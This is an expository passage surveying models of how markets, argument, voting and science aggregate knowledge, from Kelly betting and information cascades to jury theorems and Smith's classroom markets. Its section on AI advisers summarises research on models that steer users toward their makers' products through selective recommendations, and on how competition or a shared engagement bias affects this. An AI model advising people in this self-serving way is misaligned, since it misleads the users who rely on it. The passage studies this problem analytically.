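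Despite the title, none of the three systems is a polycentric planner, meaning one with several partly independent decision centres. Fernández Salguero suggests that a later version could include regional planners and sector councils. That would be useful because it might keep some of the coordination of a single plan while letting regions act on different beliefs.

The simulation's program worked through a table of 2,600 sectors in about eight thousandths of a second. On this point in the older debate, Lange was right that a computer could find the answer for a static economy with fixed recipes in less than a second. But every product and production method in the simulation exists from the start, so neither the planner nor any firm can invent a better furnace or a new kind of boot. Innovation appears only as a penalty in the score. A fairer comparison would let the planner and the firms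 search for new products, bear the losses from their failures and discover that their assumptions about the economy were wrong.

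## Models of whether markets reward accurate beliefs

Hayek thought competition helps partly because it disappoints people who guessed wrong. Other economists made the stronger claim that these people also lose money, so that those with the most accurate beliefs end up with most of the wealth and most of the influence on prices. *Market Selection and Asset Pricing* (Blume and Easley, 2008) calls this the market selection hypothesis. In 1953 Milton Friedman used it to answer critics who doubted that managers knew enough to maximise profits. He argued that firms that happened to act like maximisers would grow and the rest would shrink. In 1964 Paul Cootner applied the idea to share prices, arguing that traders who forecast better than average would get richer, their forecasts would carry more weight, and prices would move closer to true values. Decades passed before anyone worked out formally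 when the hypothesis holds.

### Two bettors with $50 each

Suppose A and B bet against each other every week on whether a shipment will arrive late. A puts the probability at 0.7 and B at 0.4. They trade tickets that pay $1 if the shipment is late. Both choose their stakes by the Kelly criterion, a rule that makes wealth grow fastest in the long run. If a bettor's belief p is above the ticket price m, she spends a fraction (p − m)/(1 − m) of her wealth on tickets. If p is below m, she stakes a fraction (m − p)/m on the opposite outcome.

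The two sides of the bet match at a price of 0.55. A stakes a third of her money, or $16.67, and B stakes 27% of his, or $13.64. The winner takes both stakes. If the shipment is late, A has $63.64 and B has $36.36.

*Learning Performance of Prediction Markets with Kelly Bettors* (Beygelzimer, Langford and Pennock, 2012) proved that the price in a market of Kelly bettors is always the average of their beliefs, weighted by their wealth. If two bettors have equal wealth and put the probability of a late shipment at 0.7 and 0.4, the price is 0.5 × 0.7 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.55. After a late shipment, the first bettor holds 0.636 of the wealth, and the price for the next shipment is 0.636 × 0.7 + 0.364 × 0.4 = 0.591.

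A statistician who initially thinks A and B are equally likely to be right would get the same numbers from Bayes' rule. When the shipment is late, she multiplies each person's prior probability of being right by the probability that person gave to a late shipment, then divides by the total. For A this gives 0.5 × 0.7 / 0.55 = 0.636, which is also A's new share of the money. The match holds in general, because a bettor with wealth share w and belief p ends up with wp/m if the event happens and w(1 − p)/(1 − m) if it doesn't. The market therefore updates by Bayes' rule, with wealth shares as the prior, through selection alone, since neither bettor has changed their mind.

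Each late shipment multiplies A's wealth relative to B's by 0.7/0.4 = 1.75, and each punctual one multiplies it by 0.3/0.6 = 0.5. If 70% of shipments really are late, the logarithm of B's relative wealth falls on average by

0.7 × ln 1.75 + 0.3 × ln 0.5 = 0.184 per round.

Over 25 rounds this comes to about 4.6, so A typically ends up with about 99 times as much money as B, who has 1% of the total. About 4% of the time, B ends up richer than A by luck.

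Beygelzimer and colleagues also proved a guarantee that holds for any sequence of outcomes, even one chosen by an adversary. They scored forecasts by log loss, which in each round is ln(1/q), where q is the probability the forecast gave to what actually happened. The market's total loss L can exceed the best bettor's total loss by at most ln(1/w), where w is that bettor's starting share of total wealth. This is because a bettor with starting share w and total loss Lᵢ ends with a share of w × e^(L − Lᵢ), which can't exceed 1. With two equally rich bettors, the market's extra loss over all rounds is at most 0.69, and with a thousand it is at most 6.9.

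Small errors take much longer to remove. If B believed 0.65 instead of 0.4, the average fall in the logarithm would be only 0.0056 per round, and it would take more than 800 rounds, or almost 16 years of weekly shipments, to reduce him to 1%.

### Offsetting errors

The guarantee compares the market with its best participant, who may not be very accurate. Suppose that half of all shipments are late. The opening price of 0.55 is then off by 0.05, because A's and B's errors partly cancel. B's belief is closer to the truth than A's, so he eventually takes nearly all the money and the price settles near 0.4, doubling the error to about 0.1. *The wisdom of the crowd in dynamic economies* makes the general point that when market selection picks out the most accurate trader, it removes whatever accuracy came from balancing opposite biases.

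The same paper gives conditions under which traders who learn from the market price can preserve the balance. Beygelzimer and colleagues' analysis of cautious betting shows how this might work. A bettor who stakes half the Kelly amount behaves like a full Kelly bettor whose belief is halfway between her own and the price. If B holds nearly all the money and the price is close to 0.4, a cautious A bets as though she believed 0.55, which is closer to the truth than 0.4, so she starts winning money back. Neither bettor can permanently take over the market, and their average gains balance at a price of 0.45.

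### Patience can beat accuracy

A and B never spend their winnings. Blume and Easley (2006), in *If You're so Smart, why Aren't You Rich?*, studied economies in which people also consume, and found that survival depends on two things when markets are complete, meaning that traders can bet on every possible outcome. One is the accuracy of a trader's beliefs and the other is her patience, or how much weight she gives to the future. Their 2008 survey combines the two in a survival index for bounded economies with repeated, independent events:

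survival index = ln(discount factor) − belief error.

The discount factor measures a trader's patience. For the logarithmic preferences that produce Kelly betting, it equals the fraction of wealth the trader keeps each round. The belief error is the average logarithmic loss calculated above, such as B's 0.184. Any trader whose index is below the highest eventually disappears.

An accurate trader can therefore lose to a slightly mistaken but more patient one. If A correctly puts the probability at 0.7 and keeps 95% of her wealth each round, while B puts it at 0.65 and keeps 96%, B wins and the price settles at 0.65. Patience makes up for large errors much less easily than for small ones. If B put the probability at 0.4, he would have to keep at least 20% more of his wealth than A to win.

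Markets can also select against open-mindedness. Blume and Easley found that among equally patient traders who learn by Bayes' rule, those who consider a wider range of possible models lose to those who consider a narrower range, as long as both ranges contain the truth. All of them eventually learn the right answer, but traders with more parameters to estimate learn more slowly. They gain nothing from considering possibilities that turn out not to matter, although those possibilities might matter if the world changed.

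When markets are incomplete, traders with accurate beliefs may not come out ahead, even if all traders are equally patient. In one of Blume and Easley's examples, a single asset doubles an investor's money each period. One trader knows this, while another wrongly believes that the asset triples it. The optimist saves more because he expects a better return, and nobody can bet against his belief. The informed trader's share of their combined wealth falls from 50% in period 1 to 2.5% in period 10. Blume and Easley admit that the example is contrived, but it shows that a trader with a mistaken belief can survive because the belief leads him to save more.

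Allowing more kinds of bets would make selection more effective, but it would also increase the losses of people who are wrong. Blume, Cogley and colleagues argue in *A Case for Incomplete Markets* (2015) that restrictions such as borrowing limits and transaction costs can improve welfare when people trade because they disagree. Society may reasonably accept a somewhat less accurate price to keep B from losing 99% of his savings.

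### Traders with false beliefs

Traders with accurate beliefs may also be unwilling to bet heavily against those without them. *Noise Trader Risk in Financial Markets* (De Long, Shleifer and colleagues, 1989) models "noise traders", whose mistaken beliefs change unpredictably. Suppose a share is worth $100 and their enthusiasm pushes it to $120. An informed trader could bet on a fall, but if the price is $140 when she has to close her position, she loses money despite being right about the share's value. Informed traders therefore hold back, and prices can stay far from true values. The noise traders bear more of the risk they create, and can therefore earn higher expected returns.

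De Long, Shleifer and colleagues (1991), in *The Survival of Noise Traders in Financial Markets*, showed that noise traders who misjudge how much returns vary can come to hold most of the wealth with a probability close to one, provided that their trades do not affect prices. Blume and Easley object that, under this condition, informed traders have no way to profit from the mistake. They add that high expected returns do not ensure survival. For example, suppose 1,000 gamblers each repeatedly bet everything they have, at even odds, on a separate coin that lands their way 60% of the time. After ten rounds only about six still have any money, but each of those has 1,024 times her original stake, so the group as a whole is about six times richer. After 20 rounds, the chance that even one of them has any money left is below 4%. Blume and Easley argue that the 1991 paper's case for noise traders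 surviving as a group relies on an infinite supply of them to keep producing lucky winners.

This objection seems right for a fixed group of traders, but it gives less reason to expect accurate prices. *The Price Impact and Survival of Irrational Traders* (Kogan, Ross and colleagues, 2006) found that mistaken traders can affect prices substantially even when their wealth has become negligible. New savers with new mistakes also keep entering real markets. And an informed trader can ruin herself by betting too much, as the gamblers did with a coin that favoured them, so markets reward accurate beliefs only in people who also size their bets sensibly.

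### Who pays to find out?

*On the Impossibility of Informationally Efficient Markets* (Grossman and Stiglitz, 1980) models a market in which traders can pay to learn something about an asset's future return. Traders who have paid buy the asset when the news is good. This raises the price, and the other traders can then infer some of the news from it.

If the price revealed everything informed traders knew, each of them could stop paying for information and do just as well by reading the price. But if nobody paid, the price would reveal nothing, and it would be worth paying again. The market can therefore reach a stable outcome only if something else also moves the price, such as random changes in supply, so that traders who pay for information keep an advantage over those who don't.

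Grossman and Stiglitz calculated how much of the information stays hidden. Let ρ² be the squared correlation between the price and what informed traders know, a their aversion to risk, c the cost of the information, and n the ratio of the knowable variation in returns to the unknowable variation. When some traders pay and others do not,

1 − ρ² = (e^(2ac) − 1)/n.

If half the variation is knowable (n = 1) and ac = 0.05, the price does not reflect about 10.5% of the information. Doubling the cost raises this share to 22%. The amount of random noise does not affect it. More noise makes the price harder to read, but this makes paying for information more profitable, so more traders buy it, and in this model the two effects cancel.

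Some mispricing must therefore remain for people to profit from correcting it. This complicates Hayek's example of a cannery owner who could respond to a tin shortage without knowing its cause. Somebody still had to find out that a mine had closed, and there would be little profit in doing so if every buyer could learn the news at once from the price.

### Copying the first few people

Rational people can also stop using information they already have. *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch, 1992) describes how this happens when people act in sequence and see one another's decisions but not the reasons for them.

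Suppose shopkeepers decide one after another whether to stock a new boot, which is equally likely to be good or bad. Each has a private hint that is right 70% of the time. The first follows her hint. The second follows his too, assuming people trust their own hint when the evidence is evenly balanced. If both stock the boot, the third can infer two favourable hints, which outweigh her own even if it is unfavourable. She stocks the boot whatever her hint says, so the fourth shopkeeper learns nothing new from her decision. He and everyone after him are in the same position as she was and also stock the boot regardless of their hints, a pattern called an information cascade.

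The first two hints are both right 49% of the time and both wrong 9% of the time. Otherwise they cancel out and the process starts again with the next pair. The cascade is therefore wrong with probability 0.09/(0.09 + 0.49), or about 16%, however many shopkeepers there are. If 101 of them pooled their hints and went with the majority, they would be wrong less than one time in 10,000.

*Information Cascades and Social Learning* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues, 2021) surveys what makes cascades better or worse. If a hint costs anything, even the second shopkeeper does better to copy the first, so the whole trade relies on one person's hint. Overconfident people can help because they act on their own hints, which reveals those hints to everyone who chooses later. Cascades are also fragile. The shopkeepers are following evidence only a little stronger than a single hint, so one published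 wear test could reverse the whole trade's decisions.

Flexible prices offer some protection against cascades. The survey explains that when traders compete for something worth the same to all of them, each purchase raises the price, which makes copying less attractive and prevents a cascade. The risk is greater where no price adjusts, such as when doctors adopt a surgical technique because their colleagues have.

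### Errors that cost the mistaken party nothing

Laboratory markets and forecasting contests can test whether people bet as these models assume, and studies of real firms can test whether firms with accurate beliefs grow. But even among perfect Kelly bettors, wealth moves only when a bet is settled and the person who was wrong pays.

The harm from a firm's false belief often falls on people outside the firm. Suppose two tanneries discharge waste into a river, and the owner of one wrongly believes that the waste is harmless. That tannery saves the cost of treatment, undercuts its rival and grows, while people in a village downstream fall ill. Market selection then favours the false belief, unless a court or a tax makes the tannery pay for the damage.

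Some questions are settled too slowly for markets to reward accurate beliefs, or are never settled. B's decline to 1% took 25 outcomes, which would take a century if the bets were on an election held every four years. Nobody could collect the winnings from a bet that a technology will destroy civilisation, so its price would stay near zero even if every trader expected the disaster.

Selection also cannot act on a belief that everyone shares. If A and B both believe 0.4 when the truth is 0.7, they have no reason to bet with each other. The price stays at 0.4 and no money changes hands, however many shipments are late. The market still meets Beygelzimer and colleagues' guarantee, since it does as well as its best participant. If a newcomer who believed 0.7 entered with $1 against $99 held by traders who believed 0.4, she would typically have half of all the money after 25 rounds and 99% after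 50. But this requires someone to form the unpopular belief and be allowed to trade on it.

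## Models of whether open argument brings out the truth

A trader with an unpopular belief needs money to bet on it and someone to settle the bet. Arguing costs less, since she can show the other traders her evidence and they can change their minds without anyone going bankrupt. But people may have reasons to hide their evidence, and even people who honestly share all of it may all be wrong. Economists have mostly modelled the first problem, while researchers who study voting and science have mostly modelled the second.

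### Rivals in front of a judge

Suppose a bootmaker knows whether his boots last one, two, three or four winters. He has a test certificate that he can show or withhold but can't forge. A buyer who thinks the four cases equally likely would expect 2.5 winters from a maker who shows her nothing, so makers of three- and four-winter boots show their certificates. Silence now means one or two winters, so the maker of two-winter boots shows his as well. Only the maker of one-winter boots stays silent, and the buyer can infer from his silence how long his boots last.

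Milgrom and Roberts (1986), in *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties*, found that a buyer like this may not need competition if she knows that the certificate exists, knows what the seller wants, and draws the right conclusion from his silence. If she can't do this, adding more interested parties is not generally enough, because they may all want to hide the same fact. Competition does help her if their interests are sufficiently opposed. A rival who gains when she learns that the boots fall apart will show her the certificate, so she no longer has to interpret anyone's silence. In Gentzkow and Kamenica's summary, everything comes out if, whatever the truth is, at least one party wants it known.

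All of this depends on the certificate being hard to forge. Vaccari (2023) points out that people can often misreport without great difficulty, in which case opposed interests no longer guarantee the right decision. Several advisers can still be better than one, even when nobody can verify their claims. Albertazzi, Ploner and Vaccari cite a 2002 result on this by the economist Marco Battaglini. In his model, the judge relies on each adviser only for the part of the question on which that adviser's interests match the judge's.

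### Why two advocates may search harder than one investigator

Milgrom and Roberts's parties already have the evidence. Dewatripont and Tirole (1999), in *Advocates*, asked who would go and look for it.

Suppose a ministry is deciding whether to change its boot order. There may be a good case for raising it and a good case for cutting it, and a search for either one succeeds half the time. If both are found, they cancel out and the order stays the same. The ministry can't see how hard anyone searched, so it can only pay according to the decision. A neutral investigator who earns a bonus when the order changes will earn it half the time if he searches on one side. If he searches on both, he earns it when exactly one search succeeds, which is also half the time, so he gains nothing from the second search. If both succeed, he can still earn the bonus by hiding one of the findings.

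Now suppose the ministry hires two advocates and pays a bonus to one if the order rises and to the other if it falls. Neither can win without searching, and each wins a quarter of the time if both search, so a bonus of more than four times the cost of a search gives both a reason to search. Each will hide evidence that helps the other side, but the other advocate is looking for that evidence.

The model assumes that advocates can conceal evidence but not invent it, that a neutral judge weighs what they present, and that the ministry can't pay for evidence directly. An institution that can, such as a software company that pays outsiders for each security flaw they find, has less need of advocates.

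### Persuaders who choose the test

Someone can also mislead a judge without lying or hiding anything, by choosing which facts to investigate. In models of "Bayesian persuasion", a persuader commits to a test before knowing its result and reports the result honestly. The judge knows how the test works and updates her beliefs correctly.

Collina, Goel and colleagues (2026) give a courtroom example in *Emergent Alignment via Competition*. Two thirds of defendants are guilty. The judge wants correct verdicts, the prosecutor wants convictions and the defence lawyer wants acquittals. If the prosecutor ignores the defence, he runs no test, because the judge will convict on the odds alone. If the defence lawyer ignores the prosecutor, she picks a test that clears every innocent defendant and half the guilty ones. A cleared defendant is then as likely to be innocent as guilty, and the judge acquits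 when the odds are even. The judge's verdicts are correct two thirds of the time, which is no better than convicting everyone without a trial.

But if the lawyers respond to each other, the prosecutor gains by adding a test that exposes the guilty defendants whom the defence's test cleared. The lawyers stop changing their tests only at an equilibrium, where neither can do better by switching, and the judge is then always right. In this example, hearing two biased sides helps the judge only once each side takes account of the other.

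The logic is quite general, because a persuader can add to what others reveal but can't take anything away. Gentzkow and Kamenica found that adding persuaders, stopping them from colluding or making their interests more opposed cannot reduce the information revealed, as long as the outcomes can be ranked by how informative they are. When they can't, more competition may leave the judge worse off. The economists Fei Li and Peter Norman later showed that the result can also fail if persuaders take turns, randomise their choice of test, or can't design tests that overlap with others' as much as they like.

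*Quantifying Theoretical AI Alignment Guarantees* (Yachbes and Tardos, 2026) studied a user with only one AI adviser, whose goal is to get her to answer "yes" to as many questions as possible. Suppose the adviser's maker sells a drug that would help 30% of patients. The adviser recommends the drug for everyone it would help and for three sevenths of the rest. That makes 60% of patients, half of whom would benefit, so a doctor has no reason to reject the advice. If she follows it, she is right about 70% of patients, the same as if she had ignored the adviser and never prescribed the drug. Yachbes and Tardos proved that the user gains nothing whenever the answers to her questions are independent of one another. If the answers are related, she may gain something, but her score is at most one and a half times what she would get alone.

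### AI companies as rival advisers

Collina and colleagues asked whether competition could protect such a user even if every AI provider has the wrong goals. Suppose a doctor is choosing between two drugs, one made by company A and the other by company B, and scores each from 0 to 1 by how much it helps the patient. Each company's model uses the doctor's scores but adds 0.3 to its own company's drug. Neither model can be trusted alone, but averaging their scores adds 0.15 to both drugs, so the doctor's ranking stays the same.

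The general condition is that some weighted mix of the providers' goals comes close to the user's. If u is the user's score for an action in a given situation and Uᵢ is provider i's score, there must be weights wᵢ that are not negative and sum to 1, and a constant c, such that

|w₁U₁ + w₂U₂ + … + c − u| ≤ ε

for every action and situation. The error ε measures how far the best mix is from what the user wants. Nobody has to know the weights or compute the mix. They only have to exist.

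Each provider commits to a fixed way of answering, as a company does when it releases a model, and then the user talks to the models and acts. Collina and colleagues proved three main results about what happens in equilibrium.

- **A fully rational user who consults everyone.** If one perfectly aligned model could teach her the best action, she does at most 2ε worse with the misaligned ones than she would have done with that model.
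- **A less rational user.** She honestly reports her current estimates in each round of conversation, and then usually but not always picks the option that looks best. She also comes close to the best possible result, provided that her information and the models' largely overlap, so that learning one makes the other less valuable. She loses a bit more because of her imperfect choices and estimates.
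- **A user who tests all the models and then signs up with the best one.** She again does at most 2ε worse than with an aligned model, and this time no assumption about the information is needed.

In the first proof, any provider could switch to answering as a perfectly aligned model would, and the user would then act on what she learned, whichever provider she learned it from. In equilibrium no provider gains from switching, so switching doesn't raise the weighted mix of their goals either. That mix is within ε of the user's own goal, so she can't be missing out on more than 2ε. The third proof is similar. If the user were doing worse than that, any provider could win her business by offering the aligned model, and at least one of them would prefer the result.

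The second result is the least practical, although it sounds the most realistic. With two possible actions and a 5% chance of failure, its formulas require about 120 trillion rounds of conversation to guarantee estimates within 0.1 of the truth. This is a worst-case figure, and real conversations may need far fewer rounds, but the theorem doesn't show that they will.

Collina and colleagues then tested whether a good mix exists. They had GPT-4.1 mini, an OpenAI model, judge 1,000 ethical scenarios as an "everyday person" and treated its answers as the user's. They also gave the model 100 reworded versions of the instructions to stand in for imperfect attempts at alignment. The best weighted mix had about 52% less squared error than the best single version. On film ratings, where the target was the average score from human viewers, the reduction was 71%. In a comparison with individual Americans'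 answers to opinion polls, a weighted combination of nine language models again matched the answers more closely than any one model. They also simulated small markets of up to six providers. The user never did worse than the theory allows, and in most cases she gained a good deal when a second provider joined.

These tests are encouraging, but they measured average error, while the theorems require a limit on the error for every action and situation, which is harder to meet. The film ratings also count against the hope that independent mistakes will cancel out, because a simple average of the models did worse than the best single model. If the errors had been independent and centred on the truth, averaging 100 models would have removed nearly all the error. The models must have had errors in common, which the fitted weights could partly correct for.

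### When every provider has the same bias

The doctor's two advisers no longer balance each other once she can also prescribe nothing. Both companies would rather sell a drug than not, so averaging their scores adds 0.15 to each drug and nothing to the option of prescribing no drug, and no choice of weights fixes this.

Suppose that, for some patients, either drug scores 0.5 and rest scores 0.6. If the doctor splits these patients evenly between the drugs, each company gets 0.8 half the time and 0.5 the other half, an average of 0.65. If she prescribes rest, each gets 0.6. So neither company has a reason to tell her that rest is best.

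If every provider's goal is the user's goal plus the same bias, every mix of their goals has that bias too, so adding more such providers would not help. A bias that adds between 0 and 0.2, depending on the action, leaves ε at 0.1 and lowers the guarantee by 0.2, however many companies there are. AI companies could plausibly share such a bias, since all of them may gain when people spend more time with their products. One adviser without the bias, such as a public health service's model with no drug to sell, would be enough to restore the guarantee. A regulator who relied on this argument would therefore need to ask what interests the providers share, as well as how many there are.

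Even if providers share no bias, users may need many of them. Collina and colleagues calculated how many are enough if each provider's goals equal the user's plus independent random error. With ten actions, ten situations and 95% confidence, having 415 providers guarantees an ε of 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1, while having six guarantees only 0.83. In a market with a handful of leading companies, users therefore can't count on random errors averaging out and have to rely on the companies' interests being opposed, as in the drug example.

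The model also assumes that all the providers see the same facts and that everyone starts with correct beliefs about the odds. It deals with providers who know the answer but would rather not share it. If they are all honestly mistaken, they have no correct answer for this kind of competition to bring out.

### Eleven judges

The classic model of honest mistakes is the jury theorem, which the Marquis de Condorcet published in 1785. If each judge is right 60% of the time and their errors are independent, a majority of 11 judges is right about 75% of the time, and a majority of 101 about 98%. If their errors are perfectly correlated, they all vote the same way and the majority is right 60% of the time, however many judges there are.

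Most real groups are somewhere in between. Suppose 80% of cases are ordinary, and each judge gets these right 70% of the time. The other 20% are misleading, perhaps because a key document is forged, and each judge gets only 20% of these right. Each judge is still right 60% of the time overall.

| Judges | Independent errors | Some misleading cases | Perfectly correlated errors |
|---|---|---|---|
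| 1 | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| 11 | 75% | 74% | 60% |
| 101 | 98% | 80% | 60% |

With 11 judges, the misleading cases make hardly any difference. With 101, the majority gets almost every ordinary case right and almost every misleading one wrong, so its accuracy can't rise above 80%. Adding a thousand more judges would not help, because the forgeries would fool about four in five of them too. Adding one person who checks documents would do more good, if the others listen to her.

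The theorem also implies that when judges are right less than half the time, a majority vote is less accurate than a single judge. If each judge is right only 40% of the time, a majority of 11 is right about 25% of the time.

Talking before a vote makes opinions less independent, but it also lets people share evidence. Ding and Pivato (2021), in *Deliberation and epistemic democracy*, modelled a group of honest people who all want the right answer but find explaining themselves tiring. They speak up only when they disagree with the current majority, and each explains one piece of evidence at a time. If only one dissenter speaks before everyone reconsiders, the group reaches the same decision as if everyone had shared everything. This requires that no two people hold the same evidence, at least one person's own evidence is evenly balanced, and the discussion doesn't start with public evidence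 that everyone already agrees with.

If all the dissenters speak at once, Ding and Pivato could guarantee this result only for groups with at most four people whose evidence leans one way. In larger groups, a burst of evidence for one side can convince everybody, including people whose unspoken evidence points the other way. Those people now agree with the majority, so they keep quiet, and the group's opinion stops changing. The order in which people speak can therefore leave a mistake uncorrected, even though nobody in the model is biased or dishonest.

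### Does diversity beat ability?

The economists Lu Hong and Scott Page made a well-known argument for mixed groups in *Groups of Diverse Problem Solvers Can Outperform Groups of High-Ability Problem Solvers* (2004). In their model, every solution to a problem has a value, and each person improves a solution in her own way until she gets stuck. Someone else then continues from there. The group stops when nobody can improve the solution.

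Their theorem assumes that no single person always finds the best solution, but that somebody can improve any other solution. It also assumes that one type of person does better alone than any other type. In a very large random pool of people, the top performers will therefore all be the same type, so a team of them gets stuck wherever one of them would. A large enough random team almost certainly includes every type, so it never gets stuck short of the best solution. For example, a team made up entirely of the best type of sole designer may stop at a boot with leaking seams, which a mixed team can fix because it includes someone who can sew.

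The mathematician Abigail Thompson argued in *Does Diversity Trump Ability?* (2014) that the diversity theorem is trivial, because its assumptions already guarantee that a group with enough types will succeed and that the "best" group consists of clones. She seems right, but a trivial theorem can still describe a real danger. The top ten scorers on one test may well share a blind spot, which is the same problem of correlated errors that affects the jury theorem. The diversity theorem can't show how often diversity outweighs ability in practice.

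Hong and Page also ran simulations in which random teams beat teams of top performers, but the problems had values scattered at random, so skill at one problem only weakly predicted skill at the next. In *Diversity, Ability, and Expertise in Epistemic Communities* (2019), Patrick Grim, Daniel Singer and colleagues made the problems less random, so that expertise carried over from one to another. Teams of the best performers then often won.

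Hong and Page's model also assumes that everyone can recognise a better solution when someone finds it. The person sewing the boot can convince the designer just by showing that it stays dry. In political arguments, such as those about a tax or a war, people often disagree about whether a proposal is an improvement.

### When scientists should talk less

If diversity of opinion is useful, communication may destroy it too early. In *The Communication Structure of Epistemic Communities* (2007), the philosopher Kevin Zollman simulated scientists who see their own results and those of the colleagues they are connected to, and use whichever of two methods currently looks better. Scientists in networks with fewer connections took longer to agree but settled on the better method more often.

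A simplified example shows why. Three doctors each try a new treatment on ten patients. On average it cures 60% of patients, while the old one is known to cure 50%. Each doctor gives up on the new treatment if it cures fewer than half of the patients she knows about. If they pool their results, there is about a 10% chance that fewer than 15 of the 30 patients recover, in which case all three go back to the old treatment and never collect the data that would show their mistake. If they don't pool their results, each has about a 17% chance of giving up, but the chance that all three do is only about 0.5%. Usually at least one carries on, and she can convince the others later.

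Zollman used the history of stomach ulcers as an illustration. In 1954 a large study failed to find bacteria in the stomach, and most researchers dropped the idea that bacteria cause ulcers. Barry Marshall and Robin Warren revived it in the 1980s and were right.

*In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?* (2017), by Sarah Rosenstock, Justin Bruner and Cailin O'Connor, shows that the effect appears only when the problem is hard, meaning that there are few scientists, small samples or methods that differ very little. On easier problems, well-connected groups were about as accurate as less connected ones and much quicker. In the example above, if each doctor had a hundred patients, the pooled results would be very unlikely to mislead by chance.

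So Zollman's result better supports continuing to fund a few people who pursue an unpopular method, since they can read everyone's results and still keep collecting their own. It is a poor reason to keep scientists from reading each other's work, especially as slow agreement harms patients.

### Arguments for democracy

Some philosophers use these models to argue that democracy tends to make good decisions as well as treat people fairly. In *Democratic Reason* (2012), Hélène Landemore draws on Hong and Page to argue that including everyone is the safest course, because nobody knows which problems a country will face or whose perspective will help. Her argument shares the model's weaknesses, above all the assumption that people will recognise a better answer. It is also weaker where the relevant expertise is easy to identify. The philosopher Fabienne Peter gives the example of a town that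 needs to know whether a planned bridge would be stable and should ask the engineer rather than hold a vote.

Elizabeth Anderson, in *The Epistemology of Democracy* (2006), preferred the philosopher John Dewey's view of democracy as a kind of experiment to the jury theorem and Hong and Page's theorem. The theorems describe how a group reaches a decision, but not what happens when the decision turns out badly. In Dewey's account, people harmed by a policy can report the harm and push for change through elections, petitions and a free press. Anderson's example is community forestry in South Asia, where groups that excluded women made worse rules because the women knew more about the forests they gathered from. On this view, a democracy can start with a bad policy and still do well, as long as complaints reach someone who has to respond.

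Cowen, Schliesser and Trantidis, in *Democracy as a competitive discovery process*, expect even less of voters and politicians, accepting that most voters know little about policy and that politicians mainly want to win. But to win, politicians have to find out what people are angry about, from polls, protests and lobbying as well as elections. Cowen and colleagues think two or three strong parties are enough for this, just as a few dominant technology companies still have to pay attention to their users. During the COVID-19 pandemic, Zoom took much of the video-calling market from Microsoft and Google. Cowen and colleagues oppose artificial barriers to new parties, such as burdensome rules for getting on the ballot, and redrawing electoral districts to protect incumbents.

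Cowen and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison with markets is limited, because a law binds even the people who voted against it. They also quote the former British prime minister Tony Blair, who warned that policies can each be popular and still lose an election as a package. A defeated party therefore can't easily tell which of its policies was the mistake. A party can also learn which policy voters want without learning whether it will work. If most voters wrongly believe that a bridge is safe, competition for their votes gives neither party much reason to close it.

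### The "marketplace of ideas"

Many people describe open argument as a market in which true ideas beat false ones as good products beat bad ones. In *Citizen Knowledge*, Herzog (2024) traces the metaphor's influence to a 1919 dissent in which the American judge Oliver Wendell Holmes praised "free trade in ideas". Herzog notes that John Milton and John Stuart Mill, who are often credited with the metaphor, wrote about something more like a battle between ideas.

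Herzog's main objection to comparing open argument with a market is that markets are good at supplying different things to people with different tastes, while a search for truth is supposed to end with everyone accepting the same answer. If people want comfort or drama, a market in ideas will supply it, and they may never discover what was false in it. People also don't give up beliefs as they give up old boots, because some beliefs are part of who they are. And richer speakers can buy more attention. The tobacco industry paid scientists to cast doubt on the link between smoking and lung cancer, which she says helped to delay regulation for decades.

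The persuasion models help to explain how that could happen. Tobacco companies and public health researchers had opposed interests, so Milgrom and Roberts's result might suggest that the truth would come out quickly. In a sense it did, since the evidence was public. But opposed interests are not enough if the judge can't tell real evidence from fake. People could not easily check the companies' claims, and many did not know who had paid for them.

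Herzog prefers to compare debate to a sporting contest, in which the players try to win but accept the rules and can admit defeat. She also thinks different settings need different rules. Courts and research institutions, where truth matters most, closely regulate who may speak, in what order and on what evidence. Journalists who always present both sides are right to do so on questions of value, but they gave a false picture of climate science for years by treating it the same way.

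This is a strong case against expecting truth to win in an unregulated debate. Contestation can still be useful under rules, as in a court where strict rules of evidence apply and each side must answer the other. The harder problem is who decides that a question is settled. Herzog admits that her proposal shifts the argument to this problem, and she expects agreement at least on clear cases, such as the shape of the Earth. In less clear cases, the body that decides may be the one that made the mistake. Mill's argument about fallibility then applies to its decision too, and outsiders need some way to reopen it with new evidence.

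## Laboratory experiments with markets and arguing groups

In a laboratory the experimenter usually knows the right answer, so there is no dispute over who decides that a question is settled. Researchers can measure how far a group of traders or debaters ends up from that answer. They can also test the models' assumptions, such as that traders learn from prices or that people recognise a good argument.

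### Shouting prices in a classroom

In *An Experimental Study of Competitive Market Behavior*, Smith (1962) ran ten markets, mostly with undergraduates. He split each class at random into buyers and sellers and gave everyone a card. A buyer's card showed the most she could pay for one unit of an imaginary good, and a seller's card showed the least he could accept. Nobody saw anyone else's card. For five to ten minutes people shouted bids and offers, and anyone could accept one. Traders aimed to make the gap between the price and their card's number as large as possible. Then the market reopened with the same cards.

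Together the cards determine a competitive price, at which buyers want as many units as sellers will supply. Nobody in the room had the information to calculate it, but prices moved strongly towards it in eight of the ten markets. The table gives average prices in three of the markets, including one of the two where they did not.

| Trading period | Competitive price $2.00 | Competitive price $10.75 | Competitive price $2.25, only sellers name prices |
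|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $1.80 | $5.29 | $2.50 |
| 2 | $1.86 | $7.17 | $2.20 |
| 3 | $2.02 | $9.06 | $2.12 |
| 4 | $2.03 | $10.90 | $2.12 |

The second market started with prices at half the competitive level, because every seller could make a profit at anything above $4. In a similar market, sellers who had taken the first low bids learned that they could have held out for more when they saw others get much higher prices a few minutes later. This was learning rather than selection, because the same people came back each time with the same cards and nobody went bankrupt.

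In the third market, the price depended on who could make offers. Only sellers could at first. The first buyers accepted offers of $2.69 to $2.80, then saw others pay as little as $2.00. They refused high offers from then on, and the average price stayed below the competitive price until Smith let buyers make bids too. In the other market that did badly, every seller had the same minimum price, $3.10, but the trading price stayed about 20 cents higher, even after demand fell. The sellers had apparently seen no point in trading at zero profit when the profits were imaginary. When Smith later ran the same design with cash payments, every trade took place at $3.10 by the third period.

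A graduate class in economic theory did best, with prices varying by less than 1% around the competitive level by the fourth period. Smith then handed out new cards that raised demand. In the next period, prices overshot the new competitive level of $3.45, averaging $3.68, and two sellers made sales even though their costs were too high for them to trade at the competitive price. The average fell to $3.52 in the following period. Convergence therefore took a few rounds of stable conditions, which real markets may not get.

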